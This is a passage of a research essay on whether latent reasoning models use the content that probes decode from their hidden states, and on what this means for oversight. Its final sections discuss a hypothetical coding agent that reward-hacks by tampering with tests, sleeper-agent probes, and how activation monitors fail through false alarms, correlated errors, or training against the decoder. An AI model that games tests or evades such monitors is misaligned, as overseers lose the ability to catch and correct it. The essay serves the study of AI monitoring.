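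When an intervention changes nothing, researchers also need to check that it could have changed something. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a probe to find a direction towards a different answer, then pushed a model's states in that direction. They had decided beforehand to test the method at the position where the model gives its answer, because a push should work there. The push changed none of 400 answers at that position, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the decoded content.

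*The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a useful way to avoid this problem in networks that predict how a physical system will move. Researchers copy the part of a state that encodes a conserved quantity from one run into another. After a single step, they check both the network's own prediction and the output of an added component trained to report the conserved quantity. If only the added component's output changes, the copying worked but the network did not use the quantity for that step.

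### Spare copies

The best-known parallel for Version 2 is the group of attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose "Mary" over "John", where self-repair hides the effect of removing heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name normally leads by 2.57. Removing the three main heads changes that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model by its activation, the output's sensitivity to it, or the effect of removing it alone.

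Their solution is to measure each component's effect twice:

score = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A backup has a high score, and an irrelevant component has a score near zero. Ranking GPT-2's heads by this score placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5 per cent of the time.

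Copies can also exist within a single activation. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a state h = (y, y), which holds the same value in both coordinates. If a probe uses the first coordinate and a researcher erases it, a new probe can read the value from the second, and so can the rest of the network. Jiang found such copies throughout a set of small networks, some of which tracked whether a string so far contained an odd number of 1s, while others tracked the combined result of a series of permutations. Erasing the probe's direction reduced their accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent, but new probes still recovered the value almost perfectly, so the small drop doesn't show that the networks didn't use the value.

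Jiang then erased directions one at a time, as in amnesic probing, until linear probes failed or the total reached 100. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance, while erasing the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9 per cent. Most of the apparently unused content was therefore necessary.

The only exception was a single training run of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Erasing 23 directions left new probes with 51.4 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, but the model solved the task as well as before. Of these results, this is the closest match to Version 1. However, the model might still have used the value in a form that linear probes can't read.

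None of these experiments fully reproduces Version 2. That would require erasing a state without effect, then writing a different value into the same state and getting the predicted new answer. Jiang came close with a larger, pretrained Mamba. Deleting any single direction at layer 22 did not hurt the model's performance, while restoring the whole activation at that layer recovered 97.5 per cent of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. But these results are not about the same state, because the restoration replaced every direction rather than only the deleted one.

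### Needed but hard to read

The middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting model are the nearest measured case to a single slot in Version 3. Huang and Chang copied a patch with a shape from an image of two shapes to the same position in an image of that shape alone. The model's answer rose from 1 to 2, even though nothing visible at that position had changed. Probes on such patches recovered the count only weakly.

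The limits of the decoders could explain this gap. The dataset had 750 training images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each activation, and the probes were linear and looked at one patch at a time. The patches may also have held only rough information about the count. When the researchers copied the same kind of patch from an image with three shapes into one with a single shape, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. A patch with only rough information can influence the answer without holding the count a record needs, either in plain form or split with another patch.

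Zhang and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B whose removal damaged performance on a spatial task more than removing any of 100 random directions did. A probe along it could tell navigation problems from logic problems only 54.0 per cent of the time, while probes along random directions averaged 82.5 per cent. Although this looks even more like Version 3 at first, the probe tested for the type of problem, and there is no reason to expect a direction that matters for spatial reasoning to encode that. The result shows that the most important direction need not be the most readable one, but not that it is unreadable.

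Small recurrent networks provide a better example of content that linear methods miss. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes "onion" codes, in which a network distinguishes positions in a sequence by the size of the vectors it stores rather than their direction. Nobody seems to have found a value split as in Version 3 in a pretrained language model, but researchers would probably miss one because they usually probe one location at a time.

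### Tests on data that are too narrow

Version 4 shows that a state can pass all three tests on one set of problems and still not hold what the tests seem to establish. If a researcher runs interchange interventions with sources drawn only from the training data, the model prints the predicted answer every time. With sources drawn from all digits, it does so only when the source problem has a = b, which is 10 per cent of the time. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that an average interchange score doesn't show where an explanation fails, and proposes finding the subsets of inputs on which the explanation holds. For Version 4, such a search would separate the sources with equal digits from the others.

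The closest experimental evidence concerns simplified copies of networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on balanced parentheses and on code completion, then simplified their internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes the simplified version did better. This supports the general warning, but the study doesn't show an internal state that passed all three tests and later turned out to hold something else.

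*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, recommends testing explanations on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but likely shortcuts should fail. For the addition network, these are problems with unequal digits. Researchers can sometimes anticipate the failure without testing such inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that a model's internal representations of familiar inputs could help predict which rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones, even when the interpretation of those representations was not a faithful causal account.

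A researcher could also create the missing case inside Version 4, using two prompts from the training data. While the network runs 3 + 3 + 2, and before it writes anything in its slot, the researcher replaces only the activation for the second digit with the one from 4 + 4 + 2. The network now has a 3 and a 4 as its first two digits, a combination that isn't in the training data. If it adds them, the slot should change from 6 to 7. In Version 4 the slot stays at 6, which shows that the second digit doesn't affect it.

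### Which gaps better methods can close

A better decoder can't close the gap in Version 1, because the sum is in the slot and the model doesn't use it. Better decoders would only find more unused content. In practice, though, some gaps come from the way researchers fit their probes.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in ordinary least-squares regression, which chooses the weights that minimise a probe's squared error. For each principal direction of the activations (the directions along which their variation is uncorrelated), the weight is

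weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. In ordinary regression, λ is zero. Suppose an important direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so ordinary regression gives it a weight of 0.5. An unused direction with a variance of only 0.0001 might have a covariance of 0.001 by chance, which would give it a weight of 10. The probe would put most of its weight on a direction that the model ignores. If λ/n is 0.1 instead, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

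Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They copied the value along each probe's direction from the model's activation for one person into its activation for another, then measured how far the model's predicted birth decade was from the first person's.

| Method | Error when decoding the year | Error after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
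| Regression with a penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The unpenalised probe decoded best, but intervening with it gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model alone. The researchers fitted and tested the probes on the same examples, so part of its decoding advantage may come from memorising them. Adding the penalty cut the intervention error by about half but made decoding somewhat less accurate. Someone who had tested only the unpenalised probe could easily have concluded that the model stored birth years without using them.

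Version 2 needs a more thorough intervention, but its two test results don't really conflict. The model uses the first copy of the sum when it is there but can work without it. Erasing both copies would show that the model depends on the sum, but not that it depends on that particular slot.

In Version 3, a nonlinear decoder applied to both slots closes the gap completely, but it is hard to know where to apply it. An activation with 768 coordinates has 294,528 pairs, and a value could be split across more than two coordinates. A decoder powerful enough to search for split values could also do the addition itself. More flexible interventions have the same weakness, since Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect interchange accuracy with them on networks that could not do the task.

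Even fairly simple maps can combine unrelated parts of a network into something that behaves like the variable a researcher expected. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that this can happen with linear maps and finds examples in practice. In one of them, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

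## What the tests find in models that reason in vectors

Coconut and CODI, which feed vectors back into the model in place of written steps, are small enough for university groups to train and analyze. Several groups did so in 2025 and 2026, and their conclusions seem to contradict one another. One group calls the latent thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning, while others find that the models often answer just as well without them. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups ran different tests, sometimes on different tasks.

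Two tasks recur in this work. In the logic puzzles, the prompt lists links between made-up categories, such as "Every bompus is a wumpus", and the model has to decide which of two categories Tom belongs to. The model is meant to follow the links from Tom and ignore the many that lead elsewhere. The arithmetic task uses grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Most of the models are versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters or of Llama with about a billion. The researchers usually train a separate model for each task and give it six latent thoughts.

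### Removing the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut the latent reasoning short by inserting the marker that makes the model answer, then measured how much of its reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing. On logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI needed 0 to 4 per cent of their thoughts on average, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 per cent of their steps. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI needed 23 to 69 per cent.

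Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all the thoughts at once. They also trained two variants of Coconut as controls. The pause-token model goes through the same stages of training, but its thought positions receive learned tokens that are the same for every problem, so it never feeds a vector back. The mixed-stage model does feed vectors back, but 30 per cent of the time it trains on an example from a different stage. These are the accuracies for GPT-2:

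| Model | Puzzles (%) | Puzzles, thoughts removed (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Arithmetic, thoughts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut's latent thoughts are clearly not necessary for the puzzles. Its advantage over models that answer directly, which reach 76 per cent in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, seems to come from its training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning or with latent thoughts, all on the same data. On the puzzles, the Coconut versions scored exactly the same with and without latent thoughts, and the CODI versions differed by at most 0.4 points.

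On arithmetic, the fall from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent when Coconut loses its latent thoughts probably overstates what they contribute, so it is weaker evidence of causal necessity than it looks. A GPT-2 that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer directly scored 16.8 per cent, so Coconut without its thoughts does worse than a model that never had any, presumably because its training did not prepare it to answer without them. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained one GPT-2 for all three ways of answering, it scored 22.1 per cent with Coconut's latent thoughts and 22.4 per cent without them.

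The results for CODI are mixed. Its developers compared separately trained Llama models on arithmetic and reported that CODI scored 24.7 points higher than direct answers. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained a single Llama for all three ways of answering and found that CODI scored about 5 points higher. Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated this and found that it scored 2.4 points lower, although it scored 5.9 points higher in their GPT-2 version.

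A large fall in accuracy when the thought positions are removed does not show that a model reasons from one latent thought to the next. The pause-token model, one of the controls in the table, has no chain of fed-back vectors, yet in the Llama versions removing these positions lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 26.8 to 3.9 per cent, a larger fall than Coconut's. Removing them also removes the computation that the model's layers carry out there.

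The mixed-stage GPT-2 scored higher without its reasoning vectors. Its training included examples from early stages, in which the model writes its steps, so it may have gone back to writing them. Its score without the vectors, 39.1 per cent, is close to the 41.9 per cent that Aswal and colleagues measured for a GPT-2 trained to reason in writing.

The result also depends on what replaces a thought. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replaced all the thoughts of a Llama version of CODI as it solved logic puzzles. Replacing them with zero vectors changed 36.9 per cent of its answers, but average thoughts changed only 0.4 per cent and random noise of the usual size 1.4 per cent. Someone who tried only zero vectors would have concluded that the model relied heavily on its thoughts.

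Li and colleagues zeroed one latent thought at a time. This changed 10 to 20 per cent of answers or more on arithmetic in several models, compared with mostly less than 10 per cent on common-sense questions. The difference between the tasks agrees with the other studies, but some of the changes may come from the zeros themselves.

### Reading the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe reach a much more favourable verdict on what the thoughts contain than on whether the model needs them. In one of their problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the logit lens to Coconut's thoughts, the top token was 30 at one position, 40 three positions later, and 70 two positions after that. The top tokens also included 3 and 10 at the position before the 30,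 and 5 and 8 at the position before the 40.

To check this on many problems, they wrote a search that works backwards from the answer. It looks for each number in the reference solution among the top ten tokens at a position earlier than the result computed from that number. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search found a complete solution for 65 per cent of correct answers, or 93 per cent if it could also take numbers directly from the question.

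The other three models reached 65 to 71 per cent with this allowance but 8 to 17 per cent without it. Their thoughts generally contain the intermediate results but not the numbers that went into them. The allowance also makes short problems easy to pass. In a two-step problem that the model answers correctly, the search typically has to find only one number, the result of the first step. The GPT-2 Coconut passed 99 per cent of two-step problems but 38 per cent of five-step ones.

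As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. They found at least one of five such solutions only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so the token lists are not so varied that any solution could be found in them. But these solutions usually have the wrong numbers and the wrong answer, so a wrong solution built from the question's own numbers would have been a harder test.

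Some failures of the search are weak evidence about the model. In one problem, Grayson earns 6 cents a week from cans and 15 from bottles, and the question asks how much he earns in four weeks. The reference solution adds 6 and 15 to get 21, then multiplies by 4. The lens showed the 6, the 15 and the correct answer, 84, in Coconut's thoughts, but not the 21. The model may have combined the last two steps, or it may have held the 21 in a form that the lens showed as "210" and "2100", which were both on the list.

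Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the models probably solve these problems by calculating the expected intermediate steps. Aswal and colleagues object that the same patterns appear in models without the supposed mechanism. In their tests, the thoughts of a pause-token GPT-2 contained the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. A GPT-2 trained only to write its steps also showed some of these results when the researchers gave it thought positions.

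These findings are compatible. The pause-token model had also trained on written solutions, and it solved about a quarter of the problems, so it may have calculated the intermediate results. This control shows that intermediate results can appear even when vectors aren't fed back. It doesn't show that they are unused, either in the control or in CODI.

The control casts more doubt on the claim that Coconut solves the puzzles by breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Coconut's developers based this interpretation on the probability the model assigned to each category after each thought. At first the probability was spread over several branches of the puzzle, and later it concentrated on those that led to the right category.

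Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause-token model. The pattern was reversed in the mixed-stage GPT-2, which does feed vectors back. Since Coconut also solves the puzzles without its thoughts, there is little reason to believe that it finds its answers by searching in them.

Whether the thoughts keep several answers open also depends on the decoder. Li and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered one way and sometimes the other. They measured how open the question still was at each thought by the probability of the less likely answer. One answer was dominant from the first few thoughts when they scored both in the model's usual answer format, but both remained plausible until the last thought when they inserted each thought into a separate prompt and looked at the next word.

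*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable verdict, calling latent thoughts "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". The paper compares the thoughts with the activations of a model that writes its steps. Across many problems, the two sets had a similar geometric arrangement, and a linear map could predict the written step's activation from the thoughts. The output layer also picked out a token of the corresponding written step 38 per cent of the time. These results are evidence that the thoughts have decodable content, but the thoughts and the written steps come from the same question, so some of the similarity would probably appear even if the thoughts had no effect on the answer.

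### Editing the question

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a stricter check that needs no reference solution. In their example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals given out is 10 times what the two have combined. The expected solution is 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39, then 39 × 10 = 390.

For this check, the researchers first read the highest-ranked whole number at each thought. In a Llama version of CODI, this number was 17 at one thought. They then list the calculations that could have produced it from the available numbers, such as 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. To choose between them, they change one number in the question, run the model again and compare the new reading with the result each calculation would give.

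| Change to the question | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The calculation 5 + 22 − 10 passes one test out of three by luck. The researchers test 22 − 5 by changing the numbers it uses three times, and it passes each time. They repeat this for the later results and work back from the final answer to assemble a solution. The solution counts as verified only if every step passes.

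The researchers applied the check to 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each a single token. With the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they verified a solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84 per cent when it had to pass two, and 67 per cent when it had to pass all three. The 93 per cent figure is the least informative because a wrong calculation can easily pass one test. But requiring all three may be too harsh, because a model can make an arithmetic mistake on the changed question. The rates were up to 49 percentage points lower for the Llama version of Coconut. For the GPT-2 version, they were up to 62 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones.

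The check edits the question, not the latent thought, so it tests only the first condition of counterfactual sensitivity, that the state follows the premises. A sum that the model computed but never used would always pass. One result in the medal problem hints that the model did use its thoughts. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals than Ali, the combined total should have been 38 and the answer 380, but the leading number at two of the thoughts was 40 and the model printed 400. We would expect the errors to match if the answer depended on the thoughts, although a single mistake elsewhere in the network could have caused both.

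Jin and colleagues edited the logic puzzles in a similar way and looked only at the answer. They changed links in 405 puzzles so that the correct category changed from one option to the other, and confirmed each change with a search program. They then measured how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched to the new answer. A GPT-2 that wrote its steps switched 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for Coconut, 3.8 per cent for CODI and 0.3 per cent for a model that answered directly.

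Coconut does well on edits that leave the answer unchanged. Jin and colleagues made such edits to 345 of the puzzles, and late in training Coconut was right on 96.8 per cent of them, compared with 20.9 per cent of the edits that changed the answer. It apparently chooses the category using some clue other than the chain of links. The edited puzzles may also look different from those in training, but the model that writes its steps does much better on them.

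The edits suggest that Coconut often doesn't follow the links at all, even while reading the prompt. That may be why it solves the puzzles equally well without its thoughts.

Jin and colleagues also traced when this happens. Coconut's training replaces the written steps with latent thoughts one at a time. As it moved from two latent thoughts to three, accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 per cent, but the rate of switching fell from 69.5 to 28.3 per cent. When the researchers delayed this move by six epochs (passes through the training data), the fall also came six epochs later, so the move seems to cause it. CODI, which trains with all six thoughts from the start, never switched often.

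The researchers then gave each latent thought a target, the first token of the category that the replaced step had reached. In a shortened training run, this raised the final switching rate from 10 to 30 per cent and improved accuracy. The remaining gap suggests that naming the right category at each thought is not enough to make the answer follow from it.

### Swapping the thoughts

Testing the second condition of counterfactual sensitivity requires changing the thoughts while keeping the question the same. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, ran this test on arithmetic problems. They changed one number in a problem to make a "twin" with a different answer, ran the model on the twin, and put the resulting thoughts into the run on the original problem. If the answer depends on the thoughts, the model should give the twin's answer.

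When the researchers transferred written steps in this way, the answer followed them for 97 per cent of pairs. When they transferred vectors, the answer followed them for 32 per cent of pairs in CODI and 7 per cent in Coconut. The figure for their own model, FLaRe, was 40 per cent after the first stage of training and 37 per cent after the second. FLaRe learns to compress written solutions into eight vectors. For a new question, it starts from random noise and gradually refines it into such vectors, which a decoder can also turn back into written steps.

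The figures for latent thoughts are low partly because the models often get the twin wrong, so the transferred thoughts are already wrong. When Ouali and colleagues counted only pairs in which FLaRe had solved both problems, its rates rose to 91 and 76 per cent. The same restriction would presumably raise the figures for CODI and Coconut too.

The twin test also can't distinguish an intermediate result from a final answer, because thoughts that already held the twin's answer would pass too. An interchange intervention rules out this possibility by using a source problem with a different last digit.

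Chang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, and its results fit poorly with their description of the thoughts as faithful. Transplanting the thoughts from one problem to another changed the answer in 2.5 per cent of cases, compared with 95.0 per cent for written steps. They still conclude that the thoughts transfer a plan, because transplanted thoughts scored 48.3 per cent, and written steps 30.0 per cent, on a measure of whether the output moved towards the other problem's answer. If this measure counts how often the output moved in that direction, we would expect about 50 per cent by chance.

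Chang and colleagues also found that removing all the thoughts changed 10.7 per cent of answers, while small adjustments to an early thought changed up to 24.1 per cent. The most effective adjustment moved the thought along the gradient that made the correct answer more probable. A researcher can find such a direction in almost any state that later layers use, so the result shows that the thought can influence the answer, but not that its original content did.

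Other experiments are more favorable to latent thoughts, especially CODI's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Cywiński and colleagues studied a Llama version of CODI and found that, when it solves three-step problems, its third latent thought regularly stores the first intermediate result and its fifth stores the second. Activation patching confirmed that the model needed these results to do well.

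Aswal and colleagues tested causal sufficiency by running a model on a problem with a different answer and restoring only the original thoughts. If P is the model's original output distribution and KL measures how far another distribution is from it, the share of the original behaviour that returns is

1 − KL(P ‖ output after restoring) / KL(P ‖ output before restoring)

On logic puzzles, restoring the thoughts recovered essentially none of the original behaviour. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together recovered much of it in the GPT-2 versions of both Coconut and CODI. In the Llama versions, restoring them still worked for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut.

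This may explain why Coconut did so badly on the twin test, since Ouali and colleagues mainly used a Llama of the same size. The Llama version of Coconut in Aswal and colleagues' study also lost almost two thirds of its arithmetic accuracy when they removed its thoughts. Its thoughts therefore seem necessary, but they don't seem to carry the content that decides the answer. The same method produced one model whose arithmetic thoughts largely determine its output and another whose thoughts don't, so no general verdict on Coconut would be accurate.

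### How influence travels

Even when the thoughts do affect the answer, they need not form a chain in which each step depends on the one before. To trace the connections, Li and colleagues zeroed the thought at step t and made the model answer early, at a later step s. The influence of t on s is

W(t, s) = average KL(answer at s, unchanged run ‖ answer at s, thought t zeroed)

In models that wrote their steps, most of the influence passed from each step to the next. In Coconut and CODI, much of it skipped intermediate steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last one. The order of latent thoughts therefore doesn't reliably show which thoughts depend on which. The matrix W provides something like the links that Chalmers wanted in a record of reasoning, but it measures only how much one thought affects another, not what content passes between them.

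Aswal and colleagues calculated which directions of small change to a thought would most affect the model's loss, and kept enough of them to account for 95 per cent of this sensitivity. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this took an average of 12 of the 768 directions on logic puzzles and 127 on arithmetic. Removing these directions hurt performance on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had little effect.

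On the puzzles, removing the sensitive directions changed nothing, but amplifying them strongly, by up to a hundred times, changed answers. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's use of its thoughts is a matter of degree. That seems right in general, but such strong amplification probably pushes the network into states it never normally enters. Their better evidence is that restoring only what the attention layers contribute at the thought positions, at normal strength, had a small effect on the puzzles.

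### Hierarchical reasoning models

Hierarchical reasoning models solve puzzles such as Sudoku without producing any language. The original has only 27 million parameters. It keeps two states, a fast one, f, and a slow one, g, and updates them in cycles. In each cycle it updates the fast state several times and the slow state once:

f ← F(f, g + x), then g ← G(g, f)

Here x is the puzzle, and F and G are small transformers. The model then reads its solution from the slow state.

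Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the slow state holds the developing solution to a Sudoku. Removing it throughout the run lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 points. When they copied it from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle's digits and overwrote some of the digits printed in the original grid. In mazes, the fast state held the developing solution for most of the run. Copying it from another maze made roughly half of the valid paths invalid, while copying the slow state had little effect until the last step.

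Linear probes on the slow state could detect with about 90 per cent accuracy whether, for example, the current solution broke a Sudoku rule. But removing the directions the probes used did no more harm than removing random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probes show what can be read from the state, not how the model works. Another possible explanation is that the model stores the same information along other directions, as Jiang found in small networks, so removing one copy makes no difference. Rodrigues and Kang got a similar result with a sparse autoencoder, whose 50 top-ranked features mattered no more than 50 random ones. The model evidently depends on the state as a whole, but neither method found a small part of it that a person can interpret and that also matters to the answer.

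Probes also found information about the whole path in both states of the maze model, but copying the fast state had a much larger effect for most of the run. A supervisor using only probes would not have known which state to monitor.

### Small models and written solutions

Most of these results come from models with at most about a billion parameters, and none come from a frontier model. Li and colleagues included versions of Coconut and CODI with 4 billion parameters, and found that zeroing a thought changed fewer answers in the stronger models. Chang and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI with 8 billion parameters, the largest size in these studies, and showed that adjusting the thoughts improved accuracy on mathematics by 0.4 to 1.8 points. This is evidence that the thoughts can influence answers in larger models too, but it doesn't test whether they hold the steps that a decoder finds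 in them.

The training data may matter even more than the size. Coconut, CODI and FLaRe all learn from written solutions, so it is not surprising that their thoughts often resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may result from this training, and that reading thoughts as words may fail for models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. They cite a 2025 study of one such model, the recurrent-depth model of Geiping and colleagues. In that study, Wenquan Lu and colleagues found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in the loops, and the words that the lens produced became less meaningful as the number of loops grew.

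The tasks are also narrow. They are grade-school problems with a few steps and a reference solution, and logic puzzles that a program can check. Even on these tasks, changing the form of the question can reverse the result. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on the same mathematics problems in two versions, one offering two possible answers and one requiring the model to produce the number itself. As training went on, replacing the thoughts with noise changed fewer answers in the two-choice version and more in the open one.

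## Which test each kind of oversight needs

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that reasons in vectors and writes nothing before it acts. The agent sometimes gets a high score by tampering with the tests instead of fixing its code, a form of reward hacking. Its supervisors may want a warning when it is about to cheat, an explanation of a particular edit, a way to correct its reasoning, or evidence that it does not aim to deceive them. A reading of the agent's activations must meet very different requirements for each of these kinds of oversight.

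### Monitorability and faithfulness

Much of the recent research on written reasoning measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...", a definition taken from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Melody Guan and colleagues. The property can be an outcome (whether the agent cheats), part of the process (whether it applied a certain theorem) or an influence (whether a hint changed its answer). The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system.

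A state can be monitorable without being a faithful record. The probe for sleeper agents detected the trigger almost perfectly, although nothing showed that the probe's direction represented danger. The reverse is possible too. If the latent states of a looped model are its reasoning, as the Ouro paper argues, they are as close to the process as a record can be, but a monitor can't predict anything from them until someone has a working decoder.

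Guan and colleagues score monitorability by multiplying the true positive rate (the share of bad cases the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of harmless cases it leaves alone). A monitor that flags 90 per cent of bad cases and 1 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. This high score doesn't take into account how common bad cases are, which affects how useful an alarm is.

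### Raising an alarm

The case for a modest standard goes like this:

1. An alarm is useful if it catches most bad cases and raises few enough false alarms for someone to check.
2. A decoder can do this by finding content that regularly accompanies the bad behaviour, even if the content doesn't cause it.
3. So an alarm needs only decodable content that predicts the behaviour reliably.

Companies already build alarms of this kind. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it fast enough for real-time use.

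When the behaviour a monitor looks for is rare, it is hard to keep the number of false alarms low enough to check. Suppose 100 of a million cases are bad, and the monitor has the error rates above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9 per cent, are real. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could flag at most 90 harmless cases, or about one in every 11,000 of them. If half of all cases were bad, about 99 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real, so a result from a balanced test set can greatly overstate how many alarms will be real in practice.

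By this calculation, an alarm can help decide what to check, but it shouldn't be treated as a finding. Suppose a second monitor checks the first one's alarms, with the same error rates and independent mistakes. It passes on 81 bad cases and about 100 harmless ones, so a human has about 181 cases to read, of which about 45 per cent are real. However, 19 bad cases are now missed instead of 10. Independence is also an optimistic assumption. If both monitors respond to the same misleading feature, the second could pass on nearly all of the 9,999 false alarms.

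How reliable an alarm has to be depends on what happens after it goes off. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when it is easy to discard the suspicious action and have the model produce another. The same is true of any check whose burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

Correlation may also not be enough, because a signal that predicts misbehaviour without causing it can stop working when conditions change. The sleeper-agent probe may have responded only to whatever set those prompts apart. If so, it would be useless against a model that misbehaved for another reason. Content that causes the behaviour should predict it more reliably in new situations.

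This is a good reason to prefer causal content when both kinds are available, but not to require it. In Version 4 of the addition network, the slot passed every causal test on problems with equal digits but gave misleading readings on the rest. Supervisors have to try an alarm on new cases whether or not it reads a cause, and those trials directly measure what they need to know. They also have to repeat the trials as the model changes, especially if it is trained against a decoder, since that can break the link between the decoder's readings and the behaviour they used to predict.

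With that qualification, the argument seems right. A 7 that the addition model computes but never uses could still be a good warning sign if the model happens to compute it only before doing something its supervisors care about.

### Explaining a decision

An idle 7 can't explain why the model printed 9, however well it predicts the answer. The argument for a stricter standard has four steps:

1. An explanation of a decision identifies content that made a difference to it.
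2. If the content made a difference, then different content would have led to a different decision, and the explanation should predict which one.
3. Of the three tests, only counterfactual sensitivity checks that prediction.
4. So an explanation needs counterfactual sensitivity.

The coding agent might edit a test both because it misread its instructions and because the edit would raise its score. If either reason was enough on its own, changing just one leaves the decision the same, although both belong in the explanation. This is the same problem as in the case of Suzy and Billy, and the remedy is similar. We can keep one reason switched off while changing the other, which is still a counterfactual test but against a different background. The number of tests can grow quickly, since ten possible reasons, each on or off, give 1,024 combinations.

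A harder problem is that a prediction can be right on average without explaining any one decision. Bürger and colleagues met it when they measured which facts about a patient influenced a model's diagnosis. The model sampled its written reasoning at random, so it might or might not reach the correct diagnosis from the same prompt. Let p₁ be how often it was correct with a given fact in the prompt, and p₀ how often it was correct without that fact. The share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is at least

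R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right 50 per cent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't, R is 0.2. At least a fifth of its correct answers depend on knowing the patient's sex, but nobody can tell which ones. The researchers therefore make claims only about collections of answers.

Supervisors of a latent reasoning model could be better placed to check a particular decision. If the model computes its thoughts without randomness, as Coconut and CODI normally do, supervisors can repeat the run that produced the decision, change one state and see whether the decision changes. The result can still mislead if the change puts the network in a state it never normally enters.

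Showing that a diagnosis changes when a state is removed isn't enough to show that the state was a reason for it. The state may only keep the signal within range. Requiring counterfactual sensitivity excludes such states, but it doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, because one network can match several rival algorithms.

### Causes first or predictions first

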